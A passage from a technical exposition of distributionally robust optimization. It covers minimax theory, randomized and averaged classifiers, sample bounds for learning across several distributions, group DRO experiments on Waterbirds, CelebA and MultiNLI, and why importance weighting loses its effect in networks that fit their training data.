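Wrong labels cause a similar loss of precision. If a fraction $p$ of a group's labels are wrong, the classifier's true error rate can be as much as $p$ above the measured one. For example, if the measured rate is 2% and 5% of the labels are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

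For group DRO, the inner maximum is easy to compute. When the adversary changes the inputs, gradient ascent finds a loss that the adversary can reach, but it may not be the highest one. If it isn't, $\hat V$ is too low by an unknown amount. A condition such as the smoothness requirement of Sinha and colleagues can rule this out.

The generalization gap has to be small for every distribution in the set. In one network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, and by 1.0 point in the largest. A developer can check this gap directly with held-out data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation, all $k$ groups' true error rates are, with probability $1-\delta$, at most their measured rates plus

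$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of held-out inputs in group $g$. Suppose that classifier B from the first section has its error rates of 5% and 10% on 10,000 held-out inputs, of which 500 belong to the small group. With 95% confidence, its true rates are then at most 6.4% and 16.1%, so no mixture of the two groups can give it an error rate above 16.1%.

A bound on cross-entropy has to be converted into a bound on the error rate. When a classifier picks the wrong class, it has given the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by 0.69, so a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 limits the error rate to about 10%. Even a valid bound may not help in choosing a classifier, because Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence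 ball can rank classifiers in the same order as the average error rate.

### The minimax theorem

Solving the training problem is easier when it doesn't matter who moves first. If the learner commits first, the outcome is $\min_\theta\max_Q R_Q(\theta)$. If the adversary commits first, it is $\max_Q\min_\theta R_Q(\theta)$, which is never higher, because the learner can now tailor the classifier to the distribution. The minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, gives conditions under which the two are equal:

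$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}R_Q(\theta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\min_{\theta\in\Theta}R_Q(\theta)$$

In the version that matters here, the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$, and both the parameter set $\Theta$ and the uncertainty set are convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and a set of parameters is compact if it is closed and bounded. The conditions on the adversary's side are easy to meet, since expected loss is linear in $Q$ and the set of all mixtures of $k$ groups is convex and compact.

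Compactness excludes games in which a player always has a more extreme move available. Suppose each side names a whole number and the learner loses if the adversary's is larger. Whoever moves second wins. Randomizing doesn't help, since for any distribution over numbers, the opponent can name a number that is almost certainly larger than the one drawn.

When the theorem applies, the game has a saddle point, a pair $(\theta^*,Q^*)$ from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. For any $Q$ in the set, the lowest loss a learner could reach on $Q$ alone is a lower bound on the best worst-case risk. If a classifier's worst-case risk is close to that bound, further training can't reduce the risk much.

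Convexity is the condition that classifiers usually violate. Take two classifiers and two inputs, with each classifier wrong on one input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose there are two inputs and two classifiers, each wrong on a different input. If the learner must name one classifier first, the adversary picks the input it gets wrong, and the loss is 1. If the adversary must first commit to showing input 1 with probability $q$, the learner picks the better classifier and loses $\min(q,1-q)$, which is at most 1/2. Moving second therefore lowers the learner's worst-case loss from 1 to 1/2. A learner that moves first can also achieve 1/2 by choosing between the classifiers with a fair coin toss, since its expected loss is then 1/2 on either input. No learner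 can guarantee a lower expected loss, because an adversary who shows each input with probability 1/2 makes any learner lose at least 1/2 on average.

### Randomizing, voting and averaging

Choosing between classifiers by coin toss works because it makes the problem convex. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities of choosing each classifier, and the set of probability distributions over classifiers is convex even if the set of classifiers is not. With finitely many classifiers and groups, a linear program can find the mixture with the lowest worst-group expected loss.

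Boosting applies the same idea to weak rules. Suppose that for every weighting of the training examples, some simple rule has a weighted error of at most $1/2-\gamma$, slightly better than guessing. By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of rules errs with probability at most $1/2-\gamma$ on each training example. More than half of the mixture's weight is therefore on rules that get that example right, so a weighted majority vote classifies every training example correctly. Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost algorithm, from their 1997 paper on online learning and boosting, builds such a vote in rounds. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples that the latest rule got wrong and lowers the others, so errors on the misclassified examples count more when the next rule is chosen.

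Neural networks pose a different problem, because training rarely finds the best network even for one fixed distribution. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, show that an approximate solver is enough. They consider $m$ loss functions with values between 0 and 1, one for each type of image corruption, for instance. For any weights on these functions, the solver returns a solution $x$ whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. In round $t$, the adversary gives loss function $i$ a weight proportional to

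$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s<t}L_i(x_s)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and the solver responds with $x_t$. After $T$ rounds, the output is a uniform random choice among the solutions found. If $\tau$ is the best worst-case loss of any single solution and $\eta$ is suitably chosen, the output's worst-case expected loss is at most

$$\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}$$

In the proof, the solver's weighted loss is at most $\alpha\tau$ in every round, because the best single solution has a loss of at most $\tau$ on every function and therefore under any weights. Over the $T$ rounds, the adversary's weights produce a loss nearly as high as if all the weight had always been on the most damaging function. The square root measures the shortfall. With four loss functions, it is 0.24 after 50 rounds and takes about 28,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. Each round requires a training run.

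In practice, far fewer rounds can be useful. Chen and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with four sets of four corruptions. After 50 rounds, the networks' average cross-entropy on the worst corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31, lower than that of networks trained on an even mix of the corruptions. Averaging the networks' predictions reduced the worst-corruption cross-entropy to between 0.19 and 0.34. Averaging can't do worse than the expected result of picking one of the networks at random, because cross-entropy is convex in the prediction, so the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the networks' losses.

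The 0-1 loss has no such property, so turning a random mixture into one fixed classifier can be difficult. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) extends the two-classifier game to $k$ classifiers and $k$ inputs, with each classifier wrong on a different input. A random choice has an expected error of $1/k$ on every input, but any single classifier has a worst-case error of 1, so a developer who draws one classifier at random and deploys it permanently loses the guarantee. A majority vote is right on every input in this example if $k$ is at least 3. In general, however, Larsen and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm always produces an efficient fixed classifier that matches the best worst-case error, even if it knows the distributions exactly.

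The proof uses distributions that give the same input different labels, as two communities might when rating the same comment. If the distributions agree on how to label each input, the conversion can be done efficiently. It draws a classifier at random for each possible input and fixes that classifier's answer for the input, handling very common inputs separately. Errors on many different inputs tend to average out, so the fixed classifier does about as well on every distribution as the random one. An attacker who resubmits an input gets the same answer every time, though a slightly altered input may get a different one.

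A learner with enough classifiers to choose from may not need randomness. In the two-by-two game, adding a third classifier that is right on both inputs would reduce the worst-case loss to 0. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2021) study two-class problems in which the learner may assign any region of the input space to either class, and the adversary may move each input by up to a fixed distance. For Euclidean spaces, they prove that it doesn't matter whether the learner or the adversary moves first, and that an equilibrium exists without randomization. The equilibrium loss equals the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the hardest data the adversary can produce.

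Such results give a lower limit on the worst-case loss, although no actual network can represent every region. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) derive computable lower bounds for cross-entropy and other convex losses. Computing the bound for a finite sample is a finite convex problem. Better training or a larger model might reduce a network's worst-case loss if it is far above the bound, but if it is close, only a weaker adversary or more informative inputs will help.

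### When no fixed weighting gives the robust model

In the convex case, a developer who knew the adversary's final distribution could nearly replace DRO with ordinary training on it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of the minimax theorem, the uncertainty set contains a distribution $Q^*$ on which the robust model $\theta^*$ also minimizes the average loss. At the saddle point, the learner can't gain by moving away from $\theta^*$ while the adversary stays at $Q^*$, so no other model has a lower loss on $Q^*$. Other models may tie with $\theta^*$, however, so average-loss training on $Q^*$ could return one that is less robust. Finding $Q^*$ is itself a robust optimization problem, so the result saves no work.

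Without convexity, $Q^*$ may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. But any weighting of the two points leads average-loss training to one of two other solutions, each with a worst-case loss of 1.0. These losses would produce such a case:

| Solution | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Average with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
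|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weighted average loss of $\theta^*$ is 0.6 for any weights, while the better of the other two never exceeds 0.5, so no weighting selects $\theta^*$. Choosing between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by a fair coin toss would give a lower expected loss, 0.5 on both points, but a developer who has to deploy a single model can't do that. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so a developer can't assume that some fixed set of group weights, such as the inverse of each group's size, will produce the model that DRO would find.

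### Equilibria of repeated retraining

In failure mining, the adversary is often a search procedure or a group of people whose choices depend on the current classifier, and they may not find its worst inputs. *Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, a post on an idea of the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, asks whether retraining against such an adversary has a resting point. The learner chooses a hypothesis $\theta$ from a convex and compact set. The adversary is a continuous function $A$ that responds with a distribution of examples $A(\theta)$, giving more probability to those that $\theta$ finds difficult. Nature supplies the labels, and the loss is convex in the hypothesis. Retraining on the adversary's examples then leads to some member of

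$$B(\theta)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta';x,y)\big]$$

A hypothesis $\theta$ is an equilibrium if it is one of its own best responses, $\theta\in B(\theta)$. Training on the examples chosen against $\theta$ then gives no reason to change it.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists. It applies to functions that, like $B$, assign a set of points to each point. The space of hypotheses must be nonempty, convex and compact, which the setup assumes. Each set $B(\theta)$ must be nonempty and convex, which holds because a continuous convex function on a nonempty, compact, convex set has a nonempty, convex set of minimizers. Finally, if a sequence of hypotheses converges and best responses to them converge too, the limit of the responses must be a best response to the limit of the hypotheses. Berge's maximum theorem ensures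 this because the loss and the adversary's response are both continuous.

An equilibrium may not have the lowest loss, because the learner's best response treats the examples as fixed and ignores how the adversary would react to a different classifier. Suppose that a spam filter's parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much it relies on a feature that is hard for spammers to fake. Its loss is $0.5+0.1\theta$ on difficult messages and 0 on easy ones, and spammers make a share $1-0.8\theta$ of the messages difficult. For any fixed share, $\theta=0$ gives the lowest loss, so it is the only equilibrium. Every message is then difficult, and the loss is 0.5. At $\theta=1$, the loss on difficult messages rises to 0.6, but only 20% of messages are difficult, so the overall loss is 0.12.

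If the adversary maximizes the same loss that the learner minimizes and the minimax theorem applies, every equilibrium has the minimax loss. An equilibrium can have a different loss when the adversary is a real attacker, who cares about their own costs and profits, or a search procedure with its own limits.

The existence proof also doesn't provide a way to find an equilibrium. According to the post, the search could in general require a lot of computation and data. Plain retraining may cycle between classifiers. In the two-by-two game, a learner who trains only on the latest failure switches from classifier 1 to classifier 2, then back again when the adversary changes inputs. Chen and colleagues avoid this cycle by basing the weights on losses from all earlier rounds and keeping all the solutions instead of just the last one.

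When both players are neural networks, an equilibrium may not exist, and gradient methods may cycle or diverge. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves convergence for a restricted class of these games. Each player is a network with one hidden layer and smooth units. The game must be convex in the learner's outputs and concave in the adversary's, although it is neither in the networks' parameters. If the networks start from suitable random parameters and take turns making gradient steps, they come within any chosen distance of an equilibrium with high probability. Simultaneous steps can diverge even in games of this kind.

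The theorem applies only to very wide networks. The required number of hidden units grows roughly with $n^3/d_{\text{in}}$ for $n$ training examples of $d_{\text{in}}$ dimensions. With 1,000 examples of 100 dimensions, that ratio is ten million. The theorem also concerns the loss on the training data, so even a network that met its conditions would need a separate bound on the generalization gap.

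### How much data several distributions need

Learning theory bounds that gap in terms of the number of samples. Let $k$ be the number of distributions, $\varepsilon$ the allowed excess over the best achievable worst-case error, and $d$ the VC dimension of the set of classifiers. The VC dimension measures the classifiers' flexibility as the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Learning one distribution takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or $d/\varepsilon$ if some classifier in the set makes no mistakes. Learning $k$ distributions separately would take $k$ times as many.

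Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, replaced this multiplication with an addition for finite sets of classifiers. Their method plays the minimax game while collecting the data. The adversary's current weights determine which distribution the learner samples next, so more data comes from the distributions where the classifier still does badly. The learner can update its choice from a single example, while the adversary needs one from each distribution to compare the losses. Their guarantee is for a randomized classifier, and for a fixed one they prove only that its worst-case error is at most twice the best plus $\varepsilon$.

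*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extended the additive sample bound to any set of classifiers with finite VC dimension, matching the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It also proved that randomization is necessary to achieve this bound, because a method that must return a single classifier from the original set needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. The table compares the main results for $d=1{,}000$, $k=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

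| Situation | Samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, no perfect classifier | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 million |
| $k$ distributions, no perfect classifier, sampled on demand | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 10.2 million |
| The same, best known method with sampling fixed in advance | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | 200 million |
| $k$ distributions, one classifier perfect on all, sampled on demand | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ | 102,000 |
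| $k$ distributions, one classifier best on all, noisy labels | $d/\varepsilon+k\min(1/\varepsilon^2,\,d/\varepsilon)$ | 300,000 |

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) gives a bound on the number of examples needed. As the best achievable error approaches zero, the bound falls gradually from the figure for cases without a perfect classifier to the lower figure for cases with one.

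The last row comes from *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026), which assumes that one classifier is best on every distribution, but that labels are wrong at random up to a fixed rate below one half. Such noise hardly changes how the number of labels needed depends on $\varepsilon$ when there is a single distribution, but with several, the learner must also verify that the classifier works on each one. With labels wrong a quarter of the time, even the best classifier has a measured error of 25%, and distinguishing it from one at 26% takes on the order of 10,000 labels per distribution. The paper proves that the learner can avoid needing these extra labels only by learning each distribution separately, which takes fewer labels overall only when $d$ is below about $1/\varepsilon$.

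Sampling on demand also takes time, because the developer must return to the sources repeatedly. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, calculate how many rounds are needed. When a perfect classifier exists, they use a version of AdaBoost that weights distributions instead of examples. After each round, a distribution gains weight if the latest classifier's error on it is too high, and the final classifier is a majority vote. Three rounds of a more elaborate form of boosting reduce the factor that multiplies $d$ from $k$ to about $\sqrt{k}$, or from 20 to about 4.5 for 20 hospitals. Without a perfect classifier, about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds are enough to reach the best sample size, ignoring logarithmic factors.

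These figures are a poor guide to how much data a large neural network needs. Its VC dimension is typically so high that the bounds require more data than anyone has, although networks often generalize from far less. The additive form is more informative because it means that twenty related sources need not require twenty times as much data as one. But this saving depends on being able to collect more data wherever the classifier is weak, so it isn't available to a developer who has only the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and can't get more.

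### Guarantees for moved inputs and wrong labels

A Wasserstein ball complicates the sampling question because its center is the training sample, so the whole set shifts when the sample changes. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the best worst-case loss over a ball around $n$ training examples with the same quantity for a ball around the true distribution. If the losses lie between 0 and $\beta$, the probability that the first falls short of the second by $2D_n+\epsilon$ or more is at most

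$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\epsilon^2}{\beta^2}\right)$$

$D_n$ depends on how flexible the set of classifiers is and, under suitable conditions, shrinks as $n$ grows. With $\beta=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the probability is about 0.03%. The radius stays fixed as $n$ grows.

Birrell and Shen's result covers adversaries that earlier guarantees left out. One can move an input beyond the usual limit but incurs a penalty for doing so. Another both moves and reweights inputs, which makes training concentrate on the most damaging examples. The result requires a loss that has an upper limit and does not change too steeply as the input moves. Its inequality compares exact optimal values, so it does not account for the error introduced when an attack fails to find the worst inputs.

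*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) includes an explicit term for wrong labels. Ordinary boosting is vulnerable to wrong labels because it keeps raising the weight of examples that its simple rules fail to fit, and many of those may be mislabeled. The paper's method instead minimizes the worst-case error rate over an uncertainty set containing every distribution on which each rule's average agreement with the labels is within $\lambda$ of its value on the training data. This problem is a linear program, which avoids the difficulty of solving the inner maximum directly, and its optimal value is the worst-case error rate. The solution is a randomized classifier. A fixed version that always gives the more probable label has at most twice the error rate, because it errs only where the randomized one errs at least half the time.

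Let $\mu$ be the weights on the rules after training, and $\mu_0$ the weights that unlimited, correctly labeled data would give. Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that the randomized classifier's error rate exceeds that of the ideal one by at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\big(\varepsilon_{\text{est}}+2P_{\text{noise}}+\lambda\big)\,\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert_1$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ bounds the sampling error in the rules' averages and $P_{\text{noise}}$ is the probability that a training label is wrong. The bound holds even if someone chose which labels to corrupt. With 10,000 examples and the default $\lambda=1/\sqrt{n}$, $\lambda$ is 0.01. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the noise term is 0.10, ten times as large. More data of the same quality would reduce $\lambda$ and the sampling error, but the noise term would stay at 0.10 until someone corrected the labels.

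## Training against the worst-off group

A developer who knows which group each training example belongs to can update the group weights during training with little extra computation. How much this helps the worst-off group depends mainly on whether the network can fit every training example. If it can, the weights have little effect on the final classifier.

### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the classifier and the adversary together. Let $q_g$ be the weight on group $g$, with all $m$ groups starting at equal weight. Each step has four parts:

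1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the classifier with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;x,y)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

In practice, the algorithm uses small batches of examples and adds momentum to the classifier's updates. It takes less than 5% longer than training to minimize the average loss for the same number of passes over the data.

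The adversary follows the same exponential rule as in Chen and colleagues' method from the previous section, but the learner takes one gradient step instead of completing a full training run. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier group DRO algorithm, which picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings.

The effect of an update is easiest to see if the adversary measures every group's loss at once. With four groups and a step size of 1, the weights change as follows:

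| Group | Loss | Old weight | $e^{\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.105 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.350 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.649 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 7.389 | 0.64 |

The exponentials add up to 11.49, and each group's new weight is its share of that total. The weighted loss rises from 0.725 to 1.40, and the next gradient step will mostly reduce group 4's loss. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give group 4 about 90% of the weight. In real training, group 4's loss should fall as the classifier adapts, and another group may then have the highest loss.

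A step size of 1 is large. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses 0.01, which would raise group 4's weight only from 0.25 to 0.253. For one task, its groups are the four medical centers that supplied the CT scans. It also adds a KL penalty that pulls the weights toward equality, to keep the weight from concentrating on one hard group. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary group DRO, and a very large penalty gives every group the same fixed weight.

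Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the algorithm converges. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss, after $T$ steps, exceeds the lowest achievable one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

The loss must be convex in the parameters, lie between 0 and $B_\ell$, and have a slope of at most $B_\nabla$. The parameters must come from a convex set and have norm at most $B_\Theta$. The bound applies to the parameters averaged over all steps, not to the final parameters.

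If all three constants are 1 and there are four groups, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 153,000 steps. Getting it down to 0.01 takes 100 times as many. With 64 groups, a bound of 0.1 takes about 85 million steps. More groups require more steps because each step samples only one group, which makes the estimate of the adversary's objective noisier. Neural networks violate the convexity assumption, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

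### Three datasets with misleading clues

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a clue that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
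| MultiNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

Each combination of label and clue is a group, so each image dataset has four groups and MultiNLI has six. The other three groups in Waterbirds are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water. In MultiNLI, the clue is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that 76% of the pairs with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

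In a talk on the work, Sagawa and colleagues reported that an ordinary Waterbirds classifier misclassified 0.4% of landbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water, but 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. Its average error rate was only 3%.

### Results with and without regularization

The experiments used standard pretrained networks: ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. Sagawa and colleagues first trained them to convergence with ordinary settings, which took 300 passes over Waterbirds, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI. They then tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting everything. One was a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass for images and three for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent, with average-loss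 training first and group DRO second:

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

At convergence, both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group. This left group DRO with almost no training loss to shift between groups, and the failures came from poor generalization.

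With a strong penalty, the network can't fit all the examples, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, average-loss training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. Regularization therefore made the worst group's accuracy much lower without group DRO, but much higher with it. Average test accuracy with group DRO was still 96.6% on Waterbirds and 93.5% on CelebA.

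Small groups still generalize worse than large ones. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the group's training loss, $n_g$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. With $C=2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adversary therefore keeps shifting weight to the small group after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$, the small groups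 gained at the expense of the large ones. The adjustment would have no effect on average-loss training, because it would only add a constant to the objective.

Group DRO can work with groups that are only approximately right. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups.

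### Fixed weights

Importance weighting is simpler because the developer sets the weights before training. If the developer knows the future distribution, each example's weight is the ratio of its future probability to its training probability. Otherwise, developers commonly weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that all groups count equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

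Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after choosing the penalty and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is held out from training for such choices. Group DRO could also use the group-size adjustment. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Importance weighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
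| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights provided most of the gain on the image datasets. On MultiNLI they did slightly worse than average-loss training, apparently because they overemphasized the rarest group at the others' expense. Weights based on inverse group size reflect how rare a group is, which may not match how hard it is, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights according to the groups' losses. There may also be no fixed weights that lead to group DRO's solution, as the two-point example in the previous section showed.

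### Why a network that fits everything ignores the weights

Importance weighting can also lose its effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) weighted one of two classes up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. Penalizing the size of the network's weights restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), got broadly the same results.

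Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain this with theorems about methods that train on a weighted sum of example losses, such as importance weighting and group DRO. The theorems apply even when the weights change at every step.

The argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and has squared loss $\frac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$. Suppose there are $n$ training inputs with more than $n$ dimensions, and that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight on example $i$ at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient descent gives

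$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Each step adds a multiple of each training input to $\theta$. The weights change only these multiples, so the total movement, $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$, is always a linear combination of the training inputs.

Only one point that training can reach in this way fits all the data. Let the inputs be the columns of a matrix $X$, and let $y$ be the vector of labels. Every reachable point has the form $\theta^{(0)}+Xa$ for some vector $a$, and it fits every label exactly when $X^\top Xa=y-X^\top\theta^{(0)}$. Because the inputs are linearly independent, $X^\top X$ has an inverse and there is a single solution:

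$$\theta^*=\theta^{(0)}+X(X^\top X)^{-1}\big(y-X^\top\theta^{(0)}\big)$$

The weights do not appear in this formula.

The last step is to show that training converges to $\theta^*$. If the training error goes to zero, $X^\top\theta^{(t)}$ approaches $y = X^\top\theta^*$, so $X^\top(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*)$ approaches zero. Because $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*$ is a combination of the inputs, multiplying it by $X^\top$ gives a vector at least $s$ times as long, where $s>0$ is the smallest singular value of $X$. The distance between $\theta^{(t)}$ and $\theta^*$ therefore goes to zero.

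For example, suppose training starts with all parameters at zero, and the data are the input $(1,0,1)$ labeled 1 and the input $(0,1,1)$ labeled $-1$. Many parameter vectors fit both labels, including $(0,-2,1)$. The example weights affect the path the parameters take and how long training takes, but training converges to $(1,-1,0)$ under any weights that let the error reach zero, even if one example counts 1,000 times as much as the other.

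Zhai and colleagues prove that the error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

Classification losses such as the logistic loss never reach zero, so the parameters keep growing, but their direction settles. For a linear classifier, Zhai and colleagues show that it settles on the direction with the largest margin, meaning the one that keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary. This direction doesn't depend on the weights either. The reason is that the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$ when the margin $z$ is large, and

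$$c\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log c)}$$

Weighting an example by $c$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log c$. For a weight of 62, the reduction is about 4.1, which matters when margins are around 5 but is negligible once they have grown into the hundreds.

If the loss has a heavier tail and falls like $z^{-\alpha}$, a weight of $c$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $c^{1/\alpha}$, and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow. Zhai and colleagues suggest such losses as one way to make the weights matter. On the six digits, the directions found by weighted and average-loss training stayed much further apart with such a loss than with the logistic loss.

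### Wide networks and the strength of the penalty

The linear argument extends to neural networks that are wide enough. Training such a network hardly moves its individual parameters, so its output stays close to a linear approximation around the starting point:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^{(0)})+(\theta-\theta^{(0)})\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)})$$

This is a linear model with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ in place of the input, so the earlier argument applies to it. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that a weighted network and an unweighted one with the same starting point end up with nearly the same predictions on every test input of bounded size. The difference is at most proportional to $w^{-1/4}$, where $w$ is the width, so the network must be 10,000 times as wide to make the bound 10 times smaller. The theorem applies to fully connected networks with smooth activation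 functions, trained indefinitely at a small learning rate. Networks in ordinary use can move far from their linear approximation, so the theorem only suggests how they will behave.

Adding a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{(0)}\rVert^2$ makes the solution depend on the weights, but the effect is small if $\mu$ is small. Suppose that a linear model starts at zero and has two training inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, both labeled 1. Its final prediction for example $i$ is then

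$$\frac{q_i}{q_i+\mu}$$

With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and $\mu=0.001$, the predictions are 0.990 and 0.999, so the weights make almost no difference. With $\mu=1$, the predictions are 0.09 and 0.47, so the weights have a large effect, but the model no longer fits either label.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this holds for wide networks. If a network trained with regularization and a weighted loss still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. The regularization penalty therefore has to raise the training loss noticeably before the loss weights can have much effect. They prove a similar result for classification, where the two networks can disagree only on test inputs close to the decision boundary.

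### How the theorems fit with the gains

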